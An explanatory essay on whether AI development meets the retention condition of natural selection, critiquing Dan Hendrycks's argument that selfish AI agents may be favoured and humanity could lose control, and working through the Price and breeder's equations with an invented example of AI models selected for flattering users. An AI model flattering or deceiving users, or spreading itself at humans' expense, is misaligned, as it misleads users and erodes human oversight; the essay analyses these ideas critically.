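# Retention in evolution by natural selection, and whether AI development satisfies it

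## The retention condition and the claim that AI meets it

Evolution by natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when its members differ, some of the differences help them reproduce, and their offspring at least partly inherit those differences. Biologists developed the theory for organisms. But this description doesn't mention genes, and later writers have applied it to many other things that vary and leave successors, including ideas, languages and computer programs.

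In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, applies the theory of natural selection to artificial intelligence. He lists three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention, his name for inheritance, means that later versions of a thing tend to resemble the earlier versions they come from. He thinks AI development easily meets the retention condition. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If such agents are also more intelligent than people, he argues, humanity could lose control of its future.

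### What inheritance does in natural selection

Psych Web's *Creativity*, an online psychology text, uses Darwin's finches as a simple example of natural selection. On an island where much of the food comes in hard shells, birds with short, stubby beaks eat better and raise more young. If chicks tend to have beaks like their parents', each generation contains more stubby-beaked birds than the last, and in time they come to dominate the population.

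Suppose instead that the shape of a chick's beak depended only on the temperature of the nest. Stubby-beaked birds would still eat better and raise more young, but their young would have the same mixture of beaks as everybody else's. The birds would vary in beak shape and in success, but the population would stay as it was because beak shape would not be inherited.

The summary of the theory that later writers cite most is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970). His first two principles are that individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour, and that these differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction. The third is "a correlation between parents and offspring in the contribution of each to future generations", which he shortens to "fitness is heritable". This means that parents who leave many descendants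 tend to have offspring who also leave many.

Lewontin stressed how little this requires. It does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation could come from genes on chromosomes, other material in the cell, or culture. It also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will undergo natural selection if one divides faster.

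He also described a case without cells. Spiegelman and his colleagues had mixed a copying enzyme with the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The mixture produced copies, some with errors, and the errors passed into further copies. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so from equal numbers the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one within 41 minutes of unchecked growth. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

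Lewontin compared these experiments with the molecules that came before life. On the view current in 1970, those molecules formed without earlier molecules as templates. He wrote that natural selection among them was impossible because they had neither reproduction nor heredity. Things can therefore fail to meet the condition of inheritance even when they vary and some last longer than others.

The 1970 wording has a flaw, and Lewontin later moved away from it. In a 1980 essay he required instead that "the variation is in part heritable", meaning that relatives resemble each other more than unrelated individuals do, and especially that offspring resemble their parents. In this version, parents pass on a trait, such as height or beak shape, rather than fitness itself.

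Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains the advantage with a simple case. Tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, but in the next generation height makes no difference to success. For example, suppose ten tall parents have three offspring each, ten short parents have one each, and every child has its parent's height. The tall share rises from half to three quarters. Everyone in the second generation then has two offspring, whatever their height. Having a successful parent gives nobody an advantage, so fitness is not heritable, yet the population has evolved. The older wording excludes this case and the newer one includes it. This is a good reason not to treat heritable fitness as necessary, and Godfrey-Smith notes that biologists usually don't.

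The later wording also requires little resemblance. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that parents and offspring need only be more alike than unrelated individuals are. Because the later wording refers to traits rather than fitness, a successful AI model does not need to have successful successors. The condition depends on whether a particular trait of the model, such as a willingness to deceive its users, appears more often in the models that come from it than in others.

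### Where the word "retention" comes from

Lewontin wrote of heritability and heredity. The term "retention" comes from a neighbouring tradition, which goes back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell and his 1960 article "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". The article describes thinking as a process in which a person with a problem tries out ideas without knowing beforehand which will work, and keeps the ones that do. Simonton, the psychologist who did most to develop the theory after Campbell, notes in his 2022 review, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, that Campbell did not cite Darwin and never claimed that "blind" variations had to be random. Campbell also did not define "blind" precisely, and relied on examples and a few suggested criteria.

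Retention in this setting is close to its everyday meaning. Psych Web describes how the infant son of the psychologist Jean Piaget waved his arms, happened to make a rattle sound, and repeated the movements that had made it. The child retained the useful movements in memory, but no movement was the parent or offspring of another.

Campbell later stated the scheme more generally in a 1969 paper, quoted by Psych Web, which listed three essentials for the evolution of new adaptive forms: variations, consistent criteria of selection, and a mechanism for the "preservation, duplication, or propagation" of the selected variants. His examples of the mechanism were the chromosomes of plants and animals and, for learning, memory. He listed "selective retention" under the criteria of selection, alongside selective elimination and selective propagation, so his phrase covers both choosing variants and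 keeping them. Hendrycks uses "retention" only for keeping them, and choosing falls under differential fitness. In his usage, a system can retain a harmful or useless trait just as well as a useful one.

Heylighen's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (1993) credits the phrase to Campbell and says he applied it only to the evolution of knowledge. This is too narrow. The 1969 list mentions chromosomes, and Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* (2003), which Bickhard completed after Campbell's death, extends the idea to the immune system and the growth of crystals. Salt needs an intermediate temperature to crystallise out of a solution. If the solution is too hot, particles do not stay where they settle and the crystal retains nothing. At absolute zero nothing moves, so no new order can form. Bickhard and Campbell write that variation and retention are "at odds".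 Hendrycks's three conditions may therefore not be independent, since a great deal of variation in a process may reduce its retention.

### What one AI system can take from another

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer through a long series of arithmetic steps. A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and operations, which developers fix before training. Its weights are the numbers those operations use, and a large network has billions of them. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples in its training data. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave entirely differently.

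A base model is a network trained on broad data, such as a large collection of text, so that developers can adapt it to many uses. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which continues training from the model's existing weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They don't have to copy the teacher's weights into the student, and the student may have a different architecture.

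Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights, but they may reuse an older system's architecture or data. A new model can therefore resemble an old one in its weights, design, training data or behaviour, and in one of these without the others.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls retention a necessary condition, which requires each new version of an agent to be similar to the version just before it. He writes that the condition holds as long as developers or AIs make each generation by copying earlier generations, learning from them or "being influenced by earlier generations in any way". Some similarity is therefore enough, and he infers from this non-zero retention that evolution by natural selection applies.

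Hendrycks describes several ways that information can pass from one AI to the next. It can be copied directly. Developers can base a new AI on an old one by adding capabilities or adjusting its weights, much as Google improves Chrome's code from version to version. AIs might one day design their successors and create the data to train them. They might also imitate earlier AIs, and he says selfish behaviour could spread in this way. He thinks even AIs trained from scratch retain information from earlier ones, because developers reuse effective architectures, datasets and training environments, which shape the new agent as surroundings shape human beings.

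That last comparison is an odd basis for the case, because biologists normally distinguish resemblance caused by a shared environment from resemblance inherited from parents. Two unrelated children who grow up in the same town may share an accent, but neither inherited it from the other. Hendrycks's routes differ greatly, and a reader can accept that copied weights carry traits forward while doubting that a shared dataset does so in the sense the theory needs.

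Hendrycks answers two likely objections. One is that AI systems do not reproduce. He replies that ideas do not reproduce either, in the sense of passing on copies of genetic information, yet people adopt ideas from the previous generation. He adds that the Price equation, a formula for the change in a population's average trait, requires only similarity between iterations.

Other accounts are stricter. Lewontin in 1970 spoke of entities that have "variation, reproduction, and heritability", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* restricts the term to lineages of reproducing entities. In its example, a kindergarten class choosing among coloured candies is selecting, but this is not natural selection because the candies form no lineage. Some of this disagreement is about words. Hendrycks rejects a narrow sense of reproduction, the copying of genes, and a model fine-tuned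 from another model seems to count as its offspring in a wider sense. But the candies show that the phrase "any similarity" is too broad, since two red candies can be very similar though neither descends from the other. Whatever the process is called, retention requires a later system to get its traits from an earlier one.

The other objection is that AI changes too fast for anything to persist. Hendrycks answers that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. If an AI population changes as much in one year as a species does over thousands, then many iterations have taken place in that year, and each still resembles its neighbour. Hendrycks is right that many small changes can add up to a large one while each generation closely resembles the last, but assumes that the changes are small. Fast change can also come from large steps, as when developers drop one design and start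 on another, and each new system would then retain less. The speed of change alone does not show whether the steps are small or large.

Hendrycks's lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, come from a course called Introduction to ML Safety and state the condition in statistical terms. They describe retention as "frequently satisfied" because the correlation between versions of agents is "usually non-zero". Hendrycks clearly means a positive correlation, since he defines retention as a tendency to resemble, although "non-zero" would also include a negative one, where later versions tend to be the reverse of earlier ones. The slides' "frequently" and "usually" are more cautious than the paper's "straightforwardly satisfied".

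The slides group the routes under three headings. Copying means running a downloaded model unchanged, including on tasks it was not trained for. Modification covers adaptation and fine-tuning, as well as training from scratch with architectures and datasets that have performed well. Imitation means that AIs learn behaviours from other AIs, roughly as people pick up ideas from one another. Distillation would fit here, though the slide does not mention it. Modification includes two quite different cases, since a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and a model trained from scratch inherits none of them.

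On another slide, Hendrycks treats the danger as a matter of degree, writing that the intensity of evolution "depends on amount of competition and variation". He doesn't include retention there. He seems to treat it as a threshold that AI has already crossed, so that only the other two conditions still need measuring.

### The claims that the argument joins

The passage on retention is short, and it runs together four claims that need different kinds of support:

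1. Natural selection requires retention.
2. Any similarity between earlier and later versions is enough for retention.
3. AI systems have that similarity to the systems before them.
4. Natural selection therefore applies to AI, given that AI systems also vary and differ in fitness.

Few people would dispute that natural selection requires retention. In the passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* reprints, Lewontin calls all three of his conditions necessary as well as sufficient. The finches whose beaks depend on the nest show why inheritance must be one of them.

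The argument that AI meets the retention condition depends mostly on the claim that any similarity is enough. That claim belongs to evolutionary theory, so no fact about AI can establish it. It is also looser than Lewontin's later wording, which compares relatives with unrelated individuals. Hendrycks's main text makes no such comparison, although an appendix to the paper is stricter. If any similarity is enough, the claim about AI hardly needs evidence, since it would be odd if engineers learned nothing from the systems they had already built. Under a stricter condition, whether AI meets it is a question of fact, and the answer may well differ between a copied model, a fine-tuned one and one that shares only a dataset with its predecessor.

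The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because natural selection could "apply" to AI and still have very little effect. The warning about selfish agents rests on a stronger premise, which Hendrycks states separately, that natural selection "may" be a dominant force in AI development. The warning also requires that the relevant traits be passed on. Passing on an architecture is not enough, because two models can have identical architectures while only one of them is honest.

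## How resemblance carries selection into the next generation

When developers build one AI model from another, a trait such as flattery may carry over strongly, weakly or not at all. An invented example shows how much this matters. Four models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test of how readily they flatter users, an average of 2.5. Users enjoy flattery, so developers prefer to build on the models that flatter most. They build nothing from the model that scored 1, and they build one, two and five new models from those that scored 2, 3 and 4 respectively, eight in all.

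Selection has acted before anyone tests the eight new models. Counting each parent's score once for every model derived from it gives one 2, two 3s and five 4s, an average of 3.5. That is one point above the average for the original four models, a difference biologists call the selection differential. *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) describes it as the effect of selection within a generation, before reproduction and transmission.

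If the derived models are exact copies of their parents, they also average 3.5. Suppose instead that the developers retrain them so heavily that every derived model scores 2.5, whatever its parent scored. The parents' success then has no effect on the next generation, as with the finches whose beaks depended on the nest.

A population can change within a single generation without inheritance. If users dropped the two lowest-scoring models and nobody built new ones, the average among the models still in use would also be 3.5. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling. He regards it as part of evolution by natural selection, but not enough on its own, because nothing has reproduced.

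### Heritability as a slope

Most real cases fall somewhere between exact copying and no resemblance. To measure where, plot each parent as a point, with its own trait along the horizontal axis and the average trait of its offspring up the vertical one. Then draw the straight line that best predicts the offspring from the parents. Heritability, in the sense this subject needs, is the slope of that line. With Z for the parent's trait and Z′ for the average trait of its offspring,

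heritability = Cov(Z′, Z) / Var(Z)

Var(Z), the variance, is the average squared distance of the parents from their mean, which is 1.25 for the four models. Cov(Z′, Z), the covariance, measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, across parents, of each parent's distance from the parents' mean multiplied by its offspring's distance from the offspring's mean. If the successors of the four models scored 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, the covariance would be 0.625 and the slope would be 0.5, so a parent that scored one point more than another would have successors that scored half a point more.

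The lowest-scoring model has no successors to plot. For a childless parent, Godfrey-Smith uses the value its offspring would have had, and the example follows him. *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection* (Bourrat 2014) instead uses the average of the whole offspring generation. This choice can matter a great deal in a small population. With exact copying, the slope for the four models is 1 on Godfrey-Smith's convention but 0.25 on Bourrat's, which gives the childless model a Z′ of 3.5.

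Biologists also use "heritability" for the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Bourrat distinguishes broad-sense from narrow-sense heritability. Broad-sense heritability counts all genetic differences, and psychologists prefer it when they want to know how much genes contribute to a trait. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects, the part of each gene's influence that does not depend on the other genes around it, because parents pass on only that part. Narrow-sense heritability can therefore be well below one even when all the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences.

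Under standard genetic mechanisms, the slope and the narrow-sense share are equal. Heywood (2005), in *An exact form of the breeder's equation*, argues that where they differ, biologists should treat the share as an approximation to the slope. For AI, the slope is more convenient in any case, because models have no genes and anyone using the share of variance would first have to decide what to count in their place.

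Bourrat points out, though, that the slope does not distinguish inheritance from the effect of a shared environment. If one company trains all its models on flattering conversations and another uses none, the slope will be positive even if no model inherited anything from its predecessor.

Unlike a share of variance, the slope can be below zero or above one. If developers responded to complaints by most strongly correcting the successors of the models that flattered users most, those successors might flatter less than the successors of other models. The slope would then be negative, and selection for flattery would reduce flattery. Godfrey-Smith suggests that such reversals may be common in culture. He distinguishes whether offspring resemble their parents from whether the parents' traits predict the offspring's, two things that tend to be conflated under the word "heritability".

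### The Price equation

George Price introduced his equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as part of "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". The equation splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

The derivation in *Price's equation made clear*, by Gardner (2020), needs only a few definitions. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. The four models average two successors each, so their relative fitnesses are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. These average one, as relative fitnesses always do. E(...) stands for the average over all parents, and ΔZ = Z′ − Z is the difference between a parent and its average offspring. The steps are then:

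1. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the next generation's average trait is E(wZ′).
2. Since Z′ = Z + ΔZ, this average equals E(wZ) + E(w ΔZ).
3. Subtracting the parents' average gives the change, E(wZ) − E(Z) + E(w ΔZ).
4. The covariance of w and Z is E(wZ) − E(w)E(Z). Because E(w) = 1, the first two terms in step 3 are exactly this covariance.

The result is the Price equation:

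change in mean Z = Cov(w, Z) + E(w ΔZ)

Cov(w, Z) measures selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait have more offspring, negative when they have fewer, and zero when there is no overall tendency either way. For the four models, E(wZ) is (0 + 1 + 3 + 10)/4 = 3.5, and subtracting the mean trait value of 2.5 leaves 1.0, which is again the selection differential.

Gardner, following Price, also writes this covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that predicts fitness from the trait. In the example, these are 1.25 and 0.8. If the models did not vary, or if flattery had no association with success, one of these factors would be zero and so would the selection term. The line fits the four models rather badly and predicts a negative fitness for the lowest scorer. The product is still exactly 1.0, because the equation holds even when fitness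 does not rise in a straight line.

E(w ΔZ) measures transmission. It averages the differences between parents and their offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, explains that a parent with few offspring adds little to the total, even if they differ greatly from it. In the example, the model that scored 1 contributes nothing, so calculating this term, unlike the slope, doesn't require knowing what its successors would have been like.

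"Transmission" is a slightly misleading name for this term. Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that it covers every cause of change that the selection term leaves out, even lightning strikes and new sources of food. If all developers switched to training data with less flattery in it, this term would include the resulting fall in scores, along with any losses from imperfect copying.

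Neither term refers to genes. Z can be any property with a numerical value, and the parents can be anything an observer can match with descendants. Price intended this breadth, and in *The Nature of Selection* (written around 1971 and published posthumously in 1995) he argued for a single model of every kind of selection, including chemical, sociological and genetical selection. The equation can also handle mixed parentage. Frank allows a descendant of several ancestors to count fractionally towards each, so a model built from two others could count half towards each.

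The same breadth weakens one of Hendrycks's replies to his critics, that the Price equation requires only similarity between iterations. The equation holds even without similarity, because its transmission term accounts for any difference between ancestors and descendants. Frank writes that the matching of descendants to ancestors can be "entirely arbitrary", with no reason to expect any likeness. So being able to write a Price equation for AI models does not show that AI development has retention, which depends on the values that go into the equation.

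### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula, which follows from the Price equation if offspring differ from the parents' mean by a fixed fraction of their own parent's difference. Under this assumption, Z′ = m + b(Z − m), where m is the parents' mean and b is the fraction. If b is 0.5, a parent 1.5 points above the mean has offspring 0.75 points above it. The fraction b is the slope of offspring on parent. The assumption also rules out any bias that pushes all offspring up or down together.

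The difference between offspring and parent is now ΔZ = −(1 − b)(Z − m). Putting this into the transmission term gives E(w ΔZ) = −(1 − b) Cov(w, Z), because the average of w(Z − m) is simply Cov(w, Z). Imperfect inheritance thus takes back a fraction 1 − b of what selection gained, and the total change is b Cov(w, Z). In words,

response = heritability × selection differential

This is the breeder's equation. Textbooks usually write it as R = h²S, where h² is the symbol for heritability. Applied to the four models, it gives these results:

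| Slope | Selection, Cov(w, Z) | Transmission, E(w ΔZ) | Change in the mean | Mean of the derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Queller gives two reasons why the slope is usually below one in organisms. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of an outstanding parent with those of a less outstanding mate, and offspring do not generally inherit the effects of their parent's environment. Something similar to the second reason could apply to AI. A model might score 4 partly because its developer instructs it to be agreeable, and another company that builds on the model need not copy those instructions.

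The breeder's equation is less general than the Price equation. Heywood divides the total change exactly into five components. The breeder's equation gives one of them, and others are systematic biases in transmission. Queller adds that the usual genetic version assumes that genes affect fitness only through the trait being studied. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* applies the formula to the first generation of selection, because selection alters the genetic variance on which later responses depend. The equation is therefore a good guide to one generation of change when its assumptions hold, which has to be checked.

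### How much a little inheritance can do

The table supports part of Hendrycks's claim that a little retention is enough. Under the same selection, the response is proportional to heritability, so a tenth of the heritability gives a tenth of the response. A slope of zero gives no response, but if offspring resemble their parents even slightly, the population moves in the direction of selection unless a bias in transmission cancels the effect.

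But weak inheritance also limits what stronger selection can achieve. Suppose developers in the example had built all eight new models from the one that scored 4. The selection differential would then be 1.5, the largest possible with these four parents. At a slope of 0.1, the average would still rise by only 0.15, to 2.65, whereas exact copying would have raised it to 4. The degree of retention therefore influences the intensity of evolution, as do competition and variation, the two influences that Hendrycks's slides list.

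The result for zero heritability depends on offspring replacing their parents. Bourrat simulated a population of 5,000 individuals of two types, A and B. In each unit of time, an A had a 70% chance of surviving and a B had a 30% chance. Every survivor then produced one offspring, which was equally likely to be an A or a B whatever its parent was. The slope of offspring on parent was therefore zero, yet the share of A rose from a half to a little over 60% before levelling off.

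The rise happened because the survivors stayed in the population alongside the new arrivals, and a surviving A was still an A. Bourrat solves this by including persistence in heritability, so that an individual that lasts from one moment to the next counts as resembling its earlier self. Old AI models can stay in use after their successors appear, so the average across all models in use could rise in the same way even if the new models inherited nothing.

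### Accounting for change and explaining it

The Price equation is an identity, so it is true by definition whatever the population does. Some critics think this makes it useless. Van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that the secret of winning is to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call the equation the equivalent of a tautology and warn that it can fool people into thinking they have modeled a system when they haven't.

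Gardner replies that a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game needs this advice. In his view, the equation provides a general definition of selection, which a model of a particular population can't. Frank believes he was the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, by which he meant that it puts the same quantity into a more revealing form. Both defenders accept that the equation can't be used to forecast anything without the fitnesses and the pattern of inheritance. This concession matters more than the rest of the dispute for an argument about the future of AI, because the equation can show what would follow if selfish models had more successors and passed on their selfishness, but someone must show separately that they will.

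Inferring causes from the two terms is also harder than it looks. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, note that fitness appears in both terms, so removing selection can alter the transmission term too. In the example of the four models with a slope of 0.5, the average rose by 0.5. With perfect inheritance it would have risen by 1.0, so imperfect inheritance reduced the rise by 0.5. If each model had left two successors, the average would not have risen at all, so selection added 0.5. These two effects add up to zero, although the actual rise was 0.5.

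The separate effects of selection and inheritance do not add up to the total change because the two interact: imperfect inheritance removes more of the gain when the successful parents are further above average. We can therefore credit selection with a gain of 1.0, half of which was lost in transmission, or with a gain of 0.5. Okasha and Otsuka's test, which removes one cause at a time, gives 0.5. Godfrey-Smith doubts that either way of dividing the change is better in principle, since one term or another always mixes the two influences.

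A more familiar problem with the selection term is that a covariance between a trait and success does not show that the trait caused the success. Suppose developers in the example cared only about capability, and the more capable models happened to flatter more. Cov(w, Z) would still be 1.0. If successors inherited both traits, flattery would spread without having contributed to the models' success. Godfrey-Smith would not count this as natural selection for flattery, because he requires differences in the trait itself to be partly responsible for the differences in reproduction.

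In *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) analysed records of 3,808 nestlings from 26 breeding seasons in a wild population of superb fairy-wrens, small birds that live in and around the botanic gardens in Canberra. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. Nestling weight was also partly heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts that the birds would get heavier over the generations, but earlier work had found no such change.

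Hajduk and colleagues used family trees of up to 13 generations to separate genetic influences from others. They found genetic variation in both weight and survival, but no evidence that genes for greater weight were associated with better survival. The estimated genetic association was slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out a modest positive effect. Weight and survival still rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that the birds' survival depended more on conditions at the time than on weight itself.

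## Whether any similarity is enough

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks writes that "as long as there is some similarity, the condition is met". "Similarity" here could be absolute, meaning that an AI model shares features with its parent, or comparative, meaning that it is more similar to its parent than to a randomly chosen member of the parent's generation.

### Absolute and comparative similarity

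New models almost inevitably resemble old ones in the absolute sense. Hendrycks's paper includes car designs in a table of things that evolve, and he attributes their retention to the influence of earlier patents, blueprints or models. Nearly every new car has four wheels, as nearly every old one did. Suppose one old design sold far better than the rest because it used little fuel. New cars will have four wheels however much fuel they use, so this similarity does nothing to spread the design's low fuel use.

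The same problem can arise within a single trait. The four models in the flattery example scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are very close together if the test runs from 0 to 100. If every derived model scores 2.5, none is more than 1.5 points from its parent, yet selection among the parents has no effect on the derived models' scores.

Now suppose two models score 0 and 100, and their successors score 30 and 70. Each successor is 30 points from its parent, a much weaker resemblance, but 70 points from the other old model. If developers build only on the high scorer, the average rises from 50 to 70.

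Godfrey-Smith (2007) concludes that any absolute degree of similarity short of 100% will be enough in some contexts and too little in others. Given variation and differences in fitness, parents and offspring only need to be more similar to each other than randomly chosen individuals of different generations are. Bourrat makes the same comparison in *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection* (2015) when he explains what it means for a trait to be heritable.

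Offspring are closer to their own parents than to random ones, as this standard requires, exactly when the slope of offspring on parent is positive. Distance here is the squared difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, averaged over all the parents. Whether offspring are matched to their true parents or to random ones, this average contains the variance of the parents, the variance of the offspring and the squared difference between their means. Only the average for true parents also contains −2 Cov(Z′, Z), and the covariance has the same sign as the slope. In the four-model example with a slope of 0.5, the average is about 0.31 for true parents and 1.56 for random ones. With a slope of zero, the two averages are equal.

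Hendrycks remarks that the Price equation requires only similarity, citing an earlier paper by Godfrey-Smith, "The Replicator in Retrospect". Godfrey-Smith described a comparative similarity when he summarised that paper's argument in 2007. So the absolute reading has little support in a source that Hendrycks relies on.

The comparison must also concern a particular trait. Godfrey-Smith notes that some of the three-part summaries could mean only that a population with a general tendency towards variation, inheritance and differences in fitness will change in some traits. He reads them as claims about one trait at a time. Hendrycks's warning about selfishness also depends on this reading.

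### Heritable traits that do not change

Comparative similarity is usually enough for selection to change a population. Godfrey-Smith gives several invented cases in which it isn't enough, even though the trait is heritable and affects fitness.

One problem is that inheritance can be biased. The philosopher Robert Brandon raised it in an unpublished manuscript, with wealth as his example. Godfrey-Smith's numerical version has twelve individuals, four at each of three levels of wealth (2, 1.67 and 1.33). The richest four have six offspring between them, the middle four have four, and the poorest four have two. But two of the richest and two of the middle group have offspring one level poorer than themselves. The next generation therefore again has four individuals at each level, even though Godfrey-Smith gives the heritability as 0.74. Selection raised average wealth by 0.11, and losses in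 transmission lowered it by the same amount.

A change to the flattery example gives the same result. With a slope of 0.5, the eight derived models averaged 3.0. Suppose the developers also give every derived model the same extra training against flattery, which lowers each score by 0.5. The successors of the models that scored 2, 3 and 4 now score 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. With one, two and five successors respectively, the new average is (1.75 + 4.5 + 13.75)/8 = 2.5, the same as the original average. The slope is still 0.5, because lowering every score by the same amount does not change it.

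In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, heritability fails among the fittest individuals. Three members of an asexual population have a height of 1 and three have a height of 2. Each short individual has one short offspring, and two of the tall ones have one tall offspring each. The remaining tall individual has seven offspring, four tall and three short. On average, taller individuals have more offspring and taller ones. The slope of average offspring height on parent height is about 0.86. But the new generation has six short members and six tall ones, so the average height is still 1.5.

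This could easily happen with AI models. Developers might make few changes to most models but heavily retrain the one on which most new models are based. A heritability calculated across all the models, each counted once, would then overstate how much of the popular model's character is passed on. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is reasonable to give more weight to parents with more offspring. But heritability then depends on fitness, and part of the appeal of the three conditions was that each could be assessed separately. Weighting also lowers the slope in his example only to about 0.67, because inheritance there is biased downwards as well.

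Selection can also favour the middle of a range. Bourrat gives offspring numbers for one such case from Godfrey-Smith. Short and tall individuals average 0.5 offspring each, always of their own type. Individuals of intermediate height average 1.5, of which two thirds are intermediate, a sixth short and a sixth tall. In a population of 50 short, 100 intermediate and 50 tall individuals, the short ones have 25 short offspring in total, the tall ones have 25 tall, and the intermediate ones have 100 intermediate, 25 short and 25 tall. The new generation is again 50 short, 100 intermediate and 50 tall. Average offspring height equals parental height for every type, so the heritability is 1.

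Godfrey-Smith combines several equations from the philosopher Samir Okasha to show why heritability alone doesn't settle the matter. With b again standing for the slope, let e be the amount by which a parent's average offspring differ from the value that the line predicts. In a slightly rearranged form, the result is

change in mean Z = b Cov(w, Z) + Cov(w, e) + E(ΔZ)

The breeder's equation gives only b Cov(w, Z). Cov(w, e) is negative when the parents with the most offspring tend to have offspring below the line. E(ΔZ) is the average difference between offspring and parents with every parent counted equally, so it includes any shift that affects all the offspring. The rounded values for the four cases are:

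| Case | b | b Cov(w, Z) | Cov(w, e) | E(ΔZ) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Four models, all successors shifted by −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| One tall parent with most of the offspring | 0.86 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Intermediate height favoured | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact cancellation looks like a coincidence, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that one might treat most of these cases as special. But he adds a genetic example that doesn't depend on such a coincidence. Suppose individuals with two different versions of a gene are of medium height and have the most offspring, while those with two copies of the same version are short or tall. The population can settle into a stable mixture even though height is heritable and affects fitness. He concludes that heritability is "quite a blunt instrument" for predicting whether a population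 will change.

A population that stays the same may still be undergoing selection. In Bourrat's example, tall individuals are the fittest. They average 1.5 offspring, a third of which are short or intermediate. Short and intermediate individuals average 0.5 offspring, all of their own type. If a population has 50 short, 50 intermediate and 100 tall members, the next generation will have the same numbers of each. According to Bourrat, this happens because natural selection and imperfect inheritance are separate processes, and here they push in opposite directions.

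He is right to separate them, as the altered flattery example shows. Both averages were 2.5, but without the extra training the eight new models would have averaged 3.0. Users' liking for flattery therefore had an effect that the two averages alone don't show. The developers have held flattery steady only by working against selection, and they would have to keep doing so for as long as users preferred it.

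### The wording in Hendrycks's appendix

In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in stating the Lewontin conditions "more precisely". A trait Z must vary, and it must covary with the quantity of information that individuals leave, partly because Z affects that quantity. The variation in Z must also be variation that "can be retained (and retained without developmental bias)".

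The words in brackets make this much stricter than the main text. Godfrey-Smith's paper ends with a similar list, in which the last condition is that "the variation is heritable, and inherited without directional bias". He added the requirement about bias to exclude cases such as Brandon's. Hendrycks changes "directional" to "developmental", which biologists more often use for the tendency of growth to produce some forms more readily than others. Hendrycks presumably means the same thing, since he says he is following Godfrey-Smith. He also changes "is heritable" to "can be retained", which is weaker, because variation that can be retained might not be.

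Both lists give sufficient conditions, so a population that doesn't meet them may still evolve by natural selection. In the flattery example, a bias of −0.3 would still have left a rise of 0.2. But Hendrycks needs sufficient conditions, because he writes that evolution by natural selection is "assured given basic conditions" and that only its intensity is in question. Variation, differences in fitness and "some similarity" are not enough to assure it. The conditions in the appendix could be, but they exclude any process in which developers push all new models in one direction, as safety training tries to do.

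Godfrey-Smith also offers a looser summary of evolution by natural selection, as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. This summary doesn't mention bias, but it classifies changes that have already happened and doesn't predict new ones. He thinks writers go wrong when they expect one formulation to both classify and predict. Hendrycks's main text seems to have this problem, since it draws a prediction from a condition loose enough to cover almost every case.

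The stricter lists apply only to populations with discrete generations, in which all members reproduce in step, a further limit that Hendrycks states but does not discuss. Godfrey-Smith illustrates what this leaves out with two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, A after one day and B after two. Every individual has two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by about 1.41, so A soon outnumbers B. AI companies don't release their models in step either, and a company that builds on its own models twice as often as its rivals could gain in the same way.

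### Okasha's alternative

When the slope is negative, a population responds to selection even though offspring do not resemble their parents. At a slope of −0.5, the average in the four-model example would fall from 2.5 to 2.0. Godfrey-Smith considers such cases Darwinian because the population responds to differences in fitness, but also "anti-Darwinian" because they are not suited to gradual improvement. His own summary excludes them because he takes inheritance to mean similarity.

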